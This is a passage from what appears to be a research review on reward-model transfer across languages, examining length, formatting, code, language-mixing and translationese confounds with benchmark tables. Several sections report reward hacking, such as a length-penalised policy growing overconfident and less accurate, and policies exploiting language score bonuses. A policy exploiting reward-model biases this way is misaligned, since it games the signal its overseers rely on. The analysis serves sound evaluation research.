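| Gemma 2 9B | Patterning with separate targets for each domain | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 |
| FsfairX | Regression on length | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 |

Every correction lowered Easy accuracy and raised Hard accuracy, while Normal accuracy moved by less than two points. The corrections changed how much style affected the models' scores, but the models' ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones in the same style stayed about the same. Regression overcorrected FsfairX, which became more accurate when the correct answer was plainer than when the incorrect answer was.

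Applying the rough method from the invented Turkish example to the Gemma model's Easy and Hard accuracies gives a content gap of about 0.8 and a style gap of about 1.1 before patterning, and about 0.6 and 0.4 afterwards. Style outweighed content before patterning and counted for less than content afterwards, although the content gap also shrank.

This trade-off makes transfer results harder to interpret, because a higher score may only reflect a stronger style bias. If the preferred answers in a target-language benchmark are mostly the more elaborate ones, a reward model that relies less on style will lose accuracy there even though it judges content no worse.

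Patterning used RM-Bench both to set the weights and to measure the result, so the benchmark is not an independent test of its gains. On RewardBench 2, which Wang and colleagues consulted when choosing their settings, accuracy fell by 1.4 points, or by 4.3 points with separate targets for each domain.

### Ways to control for length

To test whether transfer depends on length, researchers can compare only response pairs of similar length. This method is easy to explain and requires no model of how length affects the score, but it discards most of the data. In the training set that Wang and colleagues used, only 23% of pairs differed by fewer than 30 words. The remaining pairs may also involve different kinds of prompts from the full set, and their responses can still differ in formatting.

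Singhal and colleagues tried a related approach, balancing the training data so that longer and shorter answers were equally likely to be preferred, then retraining their reward models. Accuracy on WebGPT fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. On RLCD, accuracy fell from 80% to 73.1%, but the correlation between length and score fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Balanced data therefore does not guarantee an unbiased reward model.

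Regression keeps all the pairs. A researcher can predict people's choices from the difference in reward and the difference in length together:

P(first answer preferred) = σ(c₁ × reward difference + c₂ × length difference).

If c₁ remains clearly positive in the target language, the score contains information about people's preferences that length does not. This assumes that the formula describes the effect of length correctly. If people prefer medium-length answers, for example, the length term would miss some of that effect, and the reward difference could pick it up.

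Regression can also fail when it pools different prompts. Lamparth and colleagues applied the *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* method to five reward models and measured the correlation between length and score on AlpacaEval prompts. The correction reduced the average size of the correlation pooled over all prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models then tended to score shorter answers higher, and for three of them the correlation was larger in size than before the correction. Best-of-n selects among answers to one prompt, so the within-prompt correlation is the relevant one. A transfer test should therefore estimate the effect of length within prompts and separately for each language.

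Counterfactual rewriting changes the length of an answer while trying to preserve its meaning. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) had GPT-4o-mini add or remove filler and repetition, and also write versions with different content but similar length. They counted a pair as length-biased if more than half of the length changes reversed a reward model's choice, and 47.4% of their pairs met this test. They had sampled only pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer, so the figure does not apply to preference data in general.

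Retraining on the rewritten pairs raised one reward model's accuracy from 24.9% to 49.3% on comparisons where people had preferred a clearly shorter answer. Its average on RewardBench rose only from 48.6% to 50.6%. The bias towards long answers was gone, but the model still scored close to chance on these tests.

Testing for length effects by rewriting answers requires changing their length without changing their content, which is not always possible. Added filler can make an answer worse, so a change in the reward model's preference may be correct. In tests of transfer across languages, the rewriting model must also work well in the target language, and its mistakes could be hardest to notice in the languages where transfer is most doubtful.

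Penalties are the simplest correction, but researchers have to choose their size. When Singhal and colleagues added one during reinforcement learning, the reward did not rise during training on WebGPT and Stack. Shinoda and colleagues used a penalised reward model to choose training data for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The policy's ordinary win rate fell from 47.5% to 40.2%, but its length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers, rose from 37.5% to 44.5%.

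Some newer methods edit the reward model's internal activity. Shinoda and colleagues held constant the activity of neurons that tracked length, paragraphs, bold type and two other features, in each case editing less than 2% of the model's neurons. Hard accuracy rose by 1.9 points for one reward model and fell by 0.8 for FsfairX. Fein and colleagues instead removed an internal direction that separated padded from concise answers. This reduced the size of the within-prompt correlation between length and score on AlpacaEval from 0.10 to 0.04, averaged over five models. Both teams used English data to find what to edit, so a transfer study would need to check that the same edit also removes the effect of length in the target language.

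A researcher can control for formatting more directly, by deleting the Markdown from both answers and scoring them again. This leaves the words unchanged in every language. A drop in accuracy would suggest that the reward model relied on formatting, although removing the layout can also make a complicated answer harder to follow. The researcher still needs to compare answers of similar length, because longer answers tend to contain more lists and headings. In the patterning experiment, pairs whose preferred answer had more list items or headings tended to receive lower weights, but this association almost disappeared among pairs of similar length.

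### When one bias replaces another

Lamparth and colleagues show that suppressing length can lead a policy to exploit a different bias, an effect they call reward bias substitution. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a strong 2025 reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. At the largest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. But the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%.

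Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Confidence probably rose because expressions of doubt take up space and reward models tend to score them poorly. Shorter answers also leave less room to work through a question, which could explain some of the lost accuracy.

The researchers also proved that no score calculated on a fixed set of test answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the true quality of every answer is known. Whether a correction succeeds depends on which answers the policy tends to produce, and the test set may not resemble them. They surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias, and none reported enough evidence to certify success. They recommend examining the answers a policy produces after optimisation and tracking at least length, confidence and flattery.

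A transfer study that controls for length and still finds good accuracy has ruled out only length as the explanation. The reward model might be responding to a confident tone or a familiar opening phrase, which can also survive translation. Studies need to control for several surface features at once, and researchers should inspect the answers that the reward model selects in the target language.

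### When length is part of quality

All of these controls could remove part of what people value, since extra length may be useful detail. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that optimising for length may be legitimate.

One category of *RM-Bench* contains harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The right response is a full answer and the wrong one is a refusal, which is usually short. After patterning, accuracy on the Easy comparisons in this category fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

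Wang and colleagues traced much of the damage to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer had been preferred to a refusal less than half as long. Patterning had given these pairs low weights and reversed the preference label in 27% of them. When they restored the normal weight and retrained, Easy accuracy in the category recovered to 83.0% without losing any of the overall gain on Hard comparisons.

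A transfer study can address the objection by reporting accuracy both with and without a length control. Without the control, accuracy includes any gains from features that correlate with length, including padding. The control removes those gains but also removes the benefit of useful detail, so it gives a more conservative estimate. If accuracy remains well above 50% after the control, length alone cannot explain the transfer. If it falls to about 50%, the result is ambiguous, and researchers need rewritten answers that separate added information from padding.

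It also helps to check whether the reward model chooses the longer answer more often than speakers of the target language do. If so, it relies too much on length, even if longer answers are often better.

### Which unit of length to use

The studies above measure length in different units. Singhal and colleagues counted tokens, Shinoda and colleagues counted characters, and Wang and colleagues counted both characters and words separated by spaces. The choice matters little within English, but the amount of content in a token, character or word varies across languages.

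Tokenisers often split other languages into more pieces than English, so the same content can take many more tokens in Hindi. Counting words by spaces fails in Chinese and Thai, which do not normally put spaces between words. Fein and colleagues used bytes when comparing language models with different tokenisers. Byte counts don't depend on the tokeniser, but they vary with the script. In UTF-8, the English word "length" has six characters and six bytes, the Russian "длина" has five characters and ten bytes, and the Chinese "长度" has two characters and six bytes.

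A practical way to compare the lengths of two answers is to remove Markdown marks, count the characters in each, and take the logarithm of the ratio. An answer twice as long as the other then gets the same value in any language. With a fixed penalty per character, the penalty for being twice as long would differ between languages, because a Chinese answer usually has far fewer characters than an English one with the same content.

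Single ratings, such as those in the summarisation data, need a different adjustment. The threshold can be a percentile, so that the rule labels a summary good if it is longer than, say, 60% of summaries in the same language. Setting the percentile threshold requires sample texts in the target language but no preference labels.

Researchers should then repeat the analysis with length measured in the reward model's own tokens, since the model processes tokens. When two answers are in the same language, the same one will usually be longer by both measures. This can change when one answer mixes languages, because English words in a Hindi answer often take fewer tokens than the Hindi words they replace.

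## Checking for English fragments and language identity

Preference data that is entirely in English can teach a reward model to favour length but not to favour English, because both answers in every pair are in English. However, answers in other languages often contain some English, and the model can judge those parts without understanding the rest.

English may appear as code or names that translation leaves unchanged, as a few words mixed into an answer, or as the whole answer. Each case can make the reward model look competent in the target language for a different reason.

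### Code, formulas and names

Translators usually leave program code, formulas and names unchanged, so an English-trained reward model can often score them without interpreting the Korean or Chinese text around them.

Much of the lead that Hong and colleagues' English reward models held came from RewardBench's reasoning category. Readable code could explain why these models did well on translated reasoning items, but not why the models trained on translations did worse. Machine translation may have damaged the code in the translated training data, for example by renaming variables, breaking indentation or inserting Chinese punctuation that a compiler rejects. Hong and colleagues don't describe any step to protect code from the translator.

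This is a hypothesis, and their published results only partly support it. If damaged training code were the problem, the models trained on translations should also be weak on the English originals, where the code is intact. With Llama-3.2-3B, they did trail the English model on English reasoning, by 15 points on average. But they also trailed by 12 points on Chat-Hard and 9 on Chat, so part of the gap probably reflects the English model's advantage in English.

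Translation may have damaged the test items too. The table shows how many percentage points lower the English Llama model scored on each translation of the benchmark than on the original.

| Category | Spanish | Italian | Korean | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 6.2 | 9.5 | 22.7 | 37.8 |
| Chat-Hard | 12.5 | 12.5 | 22.4 | 17.8 |
| Safety | 0.9 | 1.5 | 5.9 | 7.6 |
| Reasoning | 23.1 | 20.4 | 22.5 | 16.2 |

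In Spanish and Italian, the model lost more on reasoning than on anything else, the opposite of what we would expect if the code were intact. ArmoRM, which Hong and colleagues did not train, lost 19 to 24 points on the same items. Gureja and colleagues used a different translation, and the ten best models they tested lost only 2.3 points on reasoning. The hypothesis may therefore need to be changed to one in which the English models learned from clean code and coped better with damaged code in the test.

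Two results fit even this version poorly. The Llama model trained on Chinese translations was the best of the four translation-trained models on English reasoning, although it was near chance on Chinese reasoning. With the larger Qwen2.5-7B, the models trained on Spanish and Italian translations beat the model trained on English on reasoning in those languages.

Hong and colleagues offer a different explanation, that English training disturbs the base model's internal representations least. They gave each reward model the same passages in five languages and measured how much its internal states for the five versions had collapsed together. English training kept the representations closest to the base model's, and Korean training caused the most collapse. Both explanations could be true, since training on damaged text might disturb the representations.

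Researchers could test the code hypothesis directly:

1. Report accuracy separately for programs, mathematics and items that contain only prose.
2. Copy the original code and formulas back into the translated test and rescore it. A large rise would show that translation had damaged the test.
3. Replace every block of code and every formula with the same neutral marker in both answers, then rescore. Any accuracy that remains must come from the rest of the text.
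4. Restore the original code in the translated training data and retrain the target-language reward models. If the English model's lead on reasoning disappears, damaged code was the cause.

Masking makes two answers identical if they differ only in code, so the third step works only for pairs that also differ in prose. The prose-only items are the clearest test of transfer between languages, because if the English model keeps its lead on them, readable code cannot be the reason.

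A high mathematics score can also mislead if the wrong answers were easy to spot. In *MM-EVAL* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024), a multilingual benchmark for reward models and LLM judges, the reward model FsfairX was right on 81% of pairs of mathematics solutions in Telugu but only 72% in English. Son and colleagues suggest that the language model that wrote the solutions made mistakes that were more obvious in languages with little training text.

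### English words inside an answer

Many non-English answers contain English words. In *TLPO* (2026), a study of how to reduce language mixing, only 63% of the original model's answers passed a check that counted any English as an error.

Suppose the better answers in a Hindi test set use more English technical terms. An English-trained reward model might choose correctly by relying on those terms, even if it can interpret little of the Hindi. Its accuracy would then fall on a test set where good answers avoid English.

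Mixing English into the output also weakens the argument by Wu and colleagues that a policy writing in another language rarely produces the words a reward model overrates. The argument holds only while the policy stays in that language, because a Spanish policy that mixes in English can exploit the words an English reward model overrates.

Son and colleagues tested how foreign words affect evaluators' judgments, using 1,203 items in Arabic, Basque, Bengali, Catalan, Korean, Spanish and Vietnamese. GPT-4o wrote the answers, and the researchers corrected or discarded the poor ones. GPT-4o then inserted words from other languages into a copy of each answer, and the researchers checked that the insertions were convincing. An evaluator should prefer the version without the insertions.

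Accuracy ranged from 53.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 97.6% for Self-Taught-Evaluator, a judge based on Llama 3.1 70B. The five reward models, all from 2024, scored between 70.8% and 87.8%. A reward model that favored foreign words would have scored below 50%, so the results count against that explanation for these models. However, the reward models did not score the clean version higher in 12% to 29% of pairs, even though the inserted words were the only intended difference.

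The inserted words were not always English, so the test cannot show how English in particular affects the models' scores. A reward model that penalizes foreign words may still score a mixed answer higher if it is better in other ways, and training can then encourage mixing. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) tracked a small model through reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers. On English mathematics problems, its rate of language mixing rose from 25% to 100%. Mixed answers earned more reward on average than single-language answers to the same problems, so training reinforced mixing without rewarding it directly.

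Developers have added explicit rewards or penalties for language. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a distilled model drifted into mixing languages during reinforcement learning unless it received a reward for language consistency. That reward slightly lowered its coding performance. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used a 72-billion-parameter reward model but added a separate penalty. When an answer to an English prompt contained non-English tokens, the penalty set its score to the lowest in the batch minus 10.

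### Answers in the wrong language

A policy may answer a Spanish prompt entirely in English. An English reward model can judge such answers well, so best-of-n may select good English answers, which a judge that ignores language will count as wins. If the unaligned policy often answers in the wrong language, a reward model can also raise the win rate just by choosing answers in the right one. In both cases, the win rate can rise even if the reward model cannot compare two Spanish answers.

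Reward models differ in how they score answers that are in a different language from the prompt. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* reports a test in which the researchers kept each prompt in its original language and scored translations of the answer into ten languages. Two reward models leaned towards English answers, while another was fairly consistent when the prompts were in Chinese.

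Multilingual preference data can also make language a confound. *CroCo* compared ways of choosing the prompt's language when the preferred and rejected answers are in different languages, and recommends using the language of the preferred answer. That may be good for training a policy, but a reward model trained on such pairs could learn to choose whichever answer matches the prompt's language, without comparing the answers' quality.

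### Whether LLM judges favour English

When the evidence for transfer is a win rate, how the judge treats language also matters. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) tested four LLM judges on the 419 items of LLMBar, a benchmark in which one of two answers follows an instruction better. The judges were GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash. GPT-4.1 Mini also translated each item into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English.

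Depending on the judge and the version, 10.7% to 14.4% of verdicts differed from the English ones. Language may not have caused all of these changes, because judges can be inconsistent within a language too. In English, swapping the order of the two answers changed 13.6% of Claude Haiku's verdicts and 9.3% of DeepSeek's. But all four judges were less accurate on the Chinese and mixed versions, by 1.6 to 6.0 points, which suggests language had an effect. Translation errors could account for some of the lost accuracy. When Yin excluded 19 items an automatic check had flagged as risky, 9.1% to 13.8% of verdicts still changed.

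Yin also used tie probes, in which the judge compares an English answer with a Chinese translation of it and should call a tie. The four judges called a tie in 82% to 98% of cases. When they picked a winner, all four chose Chinese more often than English. These judges were less reliable outside English, but they had no general preference for English answers.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, found more evidence of an English preference. Seven judges chose between a correct and an incorrect answer to multiple-choice questions, with one answer in English and the other in one of 14 languages. The researchers compared each judge's accuracy when the English answer was correct with its accuracy when the other answer was. With English questions, most judges did better when the English answer was correct, even though the researchers had instructed them to ignore language.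 When the question was in the other language, Aya Expanse almost always leaned towards English and M-Prometheus almost always leaned away from it.

The judges in *Fairness or Fluency?* could not call a tie. This may explain part of the difference, because a forced choice can reveal a weak preference. The two studies also used different judges and tasks. A transfer study therefore cannot assume which language its judge favors, and should test that judge on the languages it will compare.

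### Scores that depend on the language

Zhou and colleagues showed in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* that language can also shift a reward model's scores. Across 23 languages, those with a smaller share of web text tended to get higher average reward scores (rank correlation −0.81). LLM judges showed a similar pattern, with differences of about half a point on a five-point scale.

The researchers then accepted every answer that scored above the median for all languages combined. On Chat-Hard, the share of answers accepted differed by 43 points between the most and least favoured languages. Even among languages with pairwise accuracy above 95%, the difference reached 34 points.

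Pairwise accuracy misses this because the shift cancels when both answers are in the same language. Between languages it does not cancel. Suppose the score of an answer in language ℓ is q + b(ℓ), where q depends on the answer's quality and b(ℓ) is a bonus for the language. The difference between a Hindi answer and an English one is then

q₁ − q₂ + b(Hindi) − b(English),

and the Hindi answer can win without being better.

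The bonus can be large. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a question asks why free speech leads to hate speech. A poor answer that accepted this premise scored −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian, though the reward model still ranked a better answer above it in both languages.

A policy that can change its language could exploit such differences. Suppose it gives 1% of its answers in a language that gets a 2-point bonus, and its answers are otherwise equally good. The reinforcement learning objective that Wu and colleagues give is highest when each answer's probability is proportional to its original probability times e^(score/β). With β = 0.5, the bonus multiplies the odds of using that language by e⁴, or about 55, and raises its share from 1% to 36%. Best-of-n with 64 samples would find at least one answer in that language for 47% of prompts, and would always select one when it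 did.

Zhou and colleagues warn of this risk but did not train a policy to test it. In their tests, the prompt and answer were always in the same language, whereas a policy can change only the answer's language. Two reward models leaned towards English in the test of cultural knowledge, which suggests that the bonus could even reverse when the prompt and answer are in different languages.

They also scored only the rejected answers in the benchmark. Son and colleagues compared good and bad texts in 122 languages and found that, in languages with little training text, bad texts scored higher and good texts scored lower than in other languages. A policy that already writes good answers might therefore lose reward by switching to such a language. To measure the incentive to switch, researchers would need to keep the prompt fixed and score translations of the policy's own answers.

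The cause of the score differences is also uncertain. Zhou and colleagues found that average scores were higher in languages whose text was harder for the underlying language model to predict. Language still helped predict the score after they accounted for this difficulty, and in ordinary chat, harder-to-predict answers within a single language often scored lower.

### Ways to control for language

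The first control is to identify the language of the policy's answers. *Magistral* (2025) describes a suitable method, developed to keep a model reasoning in the user's language. The developers removed code and mathematical notation, ran a language classifier on the problem, the reasoning and the answer, and gave a small reward if all three matched. A transfer study can use the same classifier, without the reward, to measure how often the policy answers in the wrong language before and after alignment. It can also recalculate the win rate using only prompts where both compared answers are in the right language. Dropping prompts can bias the comparison, so researchers should report the win rate on all prompts as well.

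A single language label for a whole answer may be too coarse to detect mixed languages. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes policies that used enough of the target language to pass a detector while still reasoning partly in English and Chinese. Classifying each sentence and counting foreign words would catch more of this mixing.

Rewarding a model for using the right language can also reward wrong answers. *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) examines a reward that gave correctness a weight of 0.7 and the right language a weight of 0.3. Because the two parts were added together, 63.1% of the positive reward went to wrong answers. Giving the language bonus only for correct answers reduced this share to zero.

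For answers that mix languages, researchers can add the difference in the share of English words to the regression that controls for length, then check whether the reward difference still helps predict people's choices. They should remove code and names before counting. In Hindi or Chinese, Latin letters are a good sign of foreign words. For Spanish, they need a classifier that labels each word, and borrowed words will make some cases unclear.

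A more direct test is to replace the English words in an answer with target-language equivalents and leave the rest unchanged. If this changes the reward model's choices much more often than native speakers' choices, the reward model relies too heavily on English. The comparison with native speakers is necessary because English terms are normal in some fields, and replacing them can make an answer worse.

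Reward model scores almost never tie exactly, so tie probes need some changes before they can test these models. Researchers can measure the average score difference between an answer and its translation, and compare it with the usual gap between good and bad answers in one language. Yin used only the better answer from each item, but given what Son and colleagues found, a probe for reward models should include bad answers too, with prompts in each language. Translating in both directions would help separate a bias toward a language from a penalty for translated text.

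When scores from different languages have to be compared, the simplest correction is to subtract an offset for each language:

offset for ℓ = mean score in ℓ − mean score over all languages.

This reduced the difference in acceptance rates in Zhou and colleagues' experiments from 33.4 to 11.6 points on average. Some of the remaining difference arose because scores were more spread out in some languages than in others, with a standard deviation of 5.9 in English and 4.7 in Persian. Particular items scoring unusually high or low in particular languages accounted for 18.8% of the variation in the corrected scores. This variation need not cancel when two answers are compared, so it can change which one scores higher.

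Offsets also depend on the data used to estimate them. If the content differs between languages, subtracting the mean can remove a real difference in quality. Testing the correction on the same data can make it look better than it is. In *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026), a related correction put five evaluators in the same order in all seven languages tested, but the researchers had fitted it to those same scores.

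*Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a fuller calibration for training in more than one language. Its reward measures how similar an answer is to a reference, but the similarity scores varied by language pair even when the meaning was the same. The researchers therefore collected scores for translations, unrelated answers and wrong answers that looked similar, and used them to adjust the reward for each language pair. Calibrating a reward model in the same way, with good and bad answers in every language, could correct differences in the spread of its scores as well as in their average.

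These corrections can make scores more comparable between languages, but they cannot make the reward model better at judging Korean prose.

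## Checking for translationese

Much of the Korean or Hindi text in reward model tests is translated from English benchmarks, and researchers sometimes translate the training data too. Translations tend to keep traces of the original, such as English word order, literal renderings of idioms and word choices that a native writer would avoid. Linguists call these traces translationese.

*Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which machine translation out of Chinese and back turned the usual term for a direct flight into an odd phrase meaning roughly "non-stop voyage". A Chinese reader could still understand the phrase but would probably notice that it was unnatural.

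The problem predates research on reward model transfer. In *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020) studied models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. Translators had translated the two sentences in each pair separately, so the pairs shared fewer words than the originals did, and the models relied heavily on shared words. Back-translating the English training data gave it similar traces of translation and improved accuracy on the translated tests. The researchers concluded that some earlier findings about transfer between languages needed to be reconsidered.

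### Where translation enters

Translation can affect a transfer study in three places.

| Where translation enters | Example | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | A Korean reward model learns from English comparisons translated into Korean | Weakens the model that the English reward model has to beat |
| Test pairs | Both answers in a Korean test are translations from English | Keeps the test closer to English than ordinary Korean would be, though translation errors can make it harder |
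| One answer in each pair | A model wrote the preferred answer in Korean, but the rejected answer is a translation | Gives the reward model a clue to the label |

Traces of translation can directly predict which answer people preferred only if the two answers differ in origin. When the same system translates both, both contain these traces, so recognising them does not help to choose between the answers. Translation can still distort the result by making the test easier or harder.

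Even a difference in origin may not meet all the conditions for a confound. English preference data contains few translations, so a reward model trained on it has had little chance to learn a preference for or against them. But it may have learned to favour fluent English over clumsy English. If that preference carries over to Korean, the model could choose a fluent answer over a badly translated one without comparing their content. Readers value fluency, so this would be real transfer, but much narrower than the transfer of a general ability to judge quality.

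### Reward models trained on translated preferences

Translationese matters for Hong and colleagues' finding that English reward models beat target-language ones, because the target-language models were trained only on translated data. Translation errors in that data would weaken them, but the test was also translated, so its resemblance to their training data should help them. The published results cannot separate the two effects.

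A comparison by Wu and colleagues helps here because they had human judgments in every language. They used each reward model directly in other languages. They also tried translate-train, which meant translating the model's training data into the target language with Google Translate and training a new reward model on the result. The table gives the average win rates for summarisation, using best-of-n with PaLM-2-L as judge.

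| Training data for the reward model | Language pairs | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments in another language, without translation | 30 | 58.8% |
| Judgments in the target language | 6 | 58.7% |
| Judgments in another language, translated into the target language | 30 | 57.5% |

Direct transfer was 1.3 points better than translate-train, but only 0.1 points better than using the target language's own judgments. Researchers who compared direct transfer only with translate-train might have concluded that foreign reward models were better than native ones. The differences are small and could be noise, so they illustrate this risk but don't measure its size.

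Wu and colleagues see the lower translate-train result as weak support for their idea that a policy more easily exploits a reward model trained in its own language. They reason that the original data and its translation express the same preferences, but acknowledge that translation quality could also explain the result.

Quality dropped when policies were fine-tuned on translated example answers, but translation was not the only difference. The translated examples also differed in topic and style, because some languages had mostly news articles and others had how-to guides. A separate experiment therefore used back-translation to isolate the effect of translation errors.

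The researchers therefore translated the target-language examples into the other language and back again. This introduced translation errors but kept the topics and most of the style. Policies fine-tuned on the back-translated examples recovered most of the lost quality, so the mismatch in topic and style had probably lowered quality more than translation had. The gap also shrank when the researchers used only WikiLingua, a collection of how-to guides that covers all six languages.

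The same method would work for preference data. Researchers could back-translate Korean speakers' comparisons through English and train one reward model on the originals and another on the back-translations. The difference between the two would show how much translation weakens a Korean reward model.

### Benchmarks translated from English

Gureja and colleagues made *M-RewardBench* by running RewardBench through Google Translate. They had people check the output and removed items whose prompts contained several translation errors or concepts specific to English. The result has 2,869 items in each of 23 languages, half of them in the reasoning category. In a further 800 items, the task is to choose the better of two translations, using human ratings of translations between English and German or Chinese.

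Zhou and colleagues, who used the benchmark to compare score levels across languages, describe it as professionally human-translated. The benchmark's own paper, which is the better authority, describes machine translation with human checking. Machine translation is often worse for languages with less training text, so some of the score differences that Zhou and colleagues attribute to language could come from the translations.

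Human checking did more to protect the labels than the style, since a pair can have the right label while both answers still read like translations. Native speakers' agreement with the labels was initially 80.0% in Spanish, 84.1% in Hindi and 86.7% in Indonesian, and rose to at least 94% after corrections. Most of the disagreements were annotation errors, such as choosing a helpful but harmful answer over a refusal. The researchers discussed these cases with the annotators before updating the labels, so the later figures are not an independent check.

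LLM judges lost less accuracy on this benchmark than other models. Results for individual models give some idea of how much of the loss came from the translations. The table shows the change in accuracy from English to the average of the 23 languages, in percentage points.

| Model | Type | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | LLM judge | −1.6 | −3.6 | −3.2 | +0.8 |
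| Llama 3.1 70B | LLM judge | −1.8 | −11.6 | −8.5 | −2.9 |
| URM-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | −20.8 | −8.0 | −3.4 | −6.6 |
| BTRM-Qwen-2-7B | Reward model | −10.3 | −4.0 | −11.7 | −4.7 |
| Tülu 2 13B DPO | Trained with DPO | −20.4 | −2.3 | −11.5 | +1.0 |

All five models judged the same translations, but in chat GPT-4 Turbo lost less than 2 points while two smaller models lost more than 20. The translations must therefore have preserved most of what a capable judge needs to tell the answers apart, and the large losses mainly reflect the models' weakness outside English. The smaller losses are harder to interpret. For example, GPT-4 Turbo's 3.6-point loss in Chat-Hard could mean that translation blurred some of the subtle differences between answers.

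Gureja and colleagues also tested the effect of translation quality. They made a second version of the benchmark with NLLB 3.3B, an open translation model that earlier work had found weaker than Google Translate, and ran ten models on both versions. Accuracy was about 1 to 3 points higher on the Google Translate version, where the best score was 83.5%, compared with 81.2% on the NLLB version.

A cruder translation should stay closer to English, yet the models did worse on it, which is some evidence against the idea that translationese makes a test easy. The translation's errors seem to have mattered more than any benefit from familiar phrasing. But both versions are machine translations, and the researchers did not test human translations or text originally written in Korean, so the experiment cannot show how well the models would do on ordinary Korean.

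Other researchers now use translated benchmarks to validate their evaluators. *CroCo* uses *M-RewardBench* results to argue that its reward model and LLM judges can tell good answers from poor ones across languages. *Lost in Translation* (2026) extends the approach to models that judge answers about images. It translates a test benchmark into 25 languages and a second dataset, meant for developing new judges, into 24. A judge that is trained on translations and does well on a translated test may still struggle with text originally written in those languages.

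Translated tests are useful because many languages have no other test data. Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks*, translated datasets for four tasks into 198 languages. They concluded that machine translation is not yet fully reliable for evaluation but is too useful to ignore. Their translated tests suggested that existing multilingual datasets, because of the languages they include, tend to overestimate how well models handle languages with little training text.

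### A benchmark with less translation

Son and colleagues argue that researchers should not machine-translate whole preference datasets. Translation errors can make a label wrong, and awkward phrasing can influence the evaluator. A translated benchmark also misses problems that rarely arise in English, such as unwanted language mixing.

*MM-EVAL* was built differently for each type of task. The chat subset contains 444 pairs of replies in seven languages, which people wrote and ranked for OpenAssistant. The mathematics subset pairs a solution that reached the correct answer with one that did not, both written by a language model in the language of the problem. A linguistics subset tests rhymes, homophones and alphabetical order, using word lists that native speakers reviewed.

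The chat subset comes closest to a test of transfer without translationese. The five reward models were right on 63% to 74% of its pairs. Gureja and colleagues note that developers train reward models mainly on English, so this suggests that some ability carries over to untranslated text. For comparison, Wu and colleagues cite earlier dialogue studies in which people agreed with each other 63% and 66% of the time. However, the subset does not control for length or formatting, so those features could explain part of the accuracy.

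#### Predicting best-of-n results

Son and colleagues then checked whether their benchmark could predict how useful a reward model would be in practice. They had Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct write 32 answers to each question in a multilingual set of competition mathematics problems. Five reward models, each with 7 to 13 billion parameters, picked the answers they scored highest. The researchers compared the results with the reward models' rankings on three benchmarks.

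*MM-EVAL* rankings accounted for about 85% of the variation in best-of-32 performance (p = 0.027), while RewardBench and *M-RewardBench* rankings were almost unrelated to it. This supports the warning that a high score on a translated benchmark may be a poor predictor of performance in use.

Translation cannot be the whole reason, though, because the original English RewardBench failed too. The content of the benchmarks probably also matters. About 40% of the items in *MM-EVAL* are mathematics problems with solutions written by a language model, and these closely resemble the task it was used to predict. Five reward models and one type of task are too few to show that *MM-EVAL* would predict the quality of chat or summaries.

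#### When only the rejected answer is a translation

In the safety subset of *MM-EVAL*, the safe and unsafe answers have different origins, which could reveal the label. The subset contains 914 harmful requests in ten languages, each with a safe and an unsafe answer. Google Translate produced the requests and the unsafe answers from English originals. GPT-4o-mini wrote the safe answers directly, refusing the request and explaining why. Son and colleagues found the safe answers more fluent as well as harmless, and argue that the translation therefore does not undermine the labels.

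A transfer study has a problem if an evaluator can choose the right answer because it reads better, without detecting that the other answer is dangerous.

The clumsier wording of the unsafe answers did not decide the result. Eight of the twelve evaluators scored below 50%, meaning they usually chose the unsafe answer anyway.

| Evaluator | Type | Accuracy on the safety subset |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 81.7% |
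| URM-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 64.1% |
| GPT-4 | LLM judge | 42.6% |
| Tülu 2.5 13B | Reward model | 40.4% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B | Reward model | 25.3% |
| FsfairX | Reward model | 14.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | LLM judge | 7.8% |

Son and colleagues suspect that the adversarial requests, which come from a dataset designed to test safety filters, caused the low scores. Many evaluators may have preferred an answer that did what the user asked.

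The differences between languages also suggest that evaluators did not rely on translationese. Averaged over the evaluators, accuracy was 18.4% lower in languages with little training text than in English. English items presumably needed no translation, so translationese should have been absent there and strongest in the languages that Google Translate handles worst. Evaluators that relied on it should have done better in those languages. The two strongest reward models could still have benefited from it, since the design does not separate fluency from safety. Testing pairs in which both answers were written directly, not translated, would settle whether they did.

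### Whether evaluators favour translated text

Son and colleagues assumed that evaluators would prefer the more fluent answer. Zhang and colleagues found that LLM judges sometimes do the opposite and choose a machine translation over a human text. They tested this as follows:

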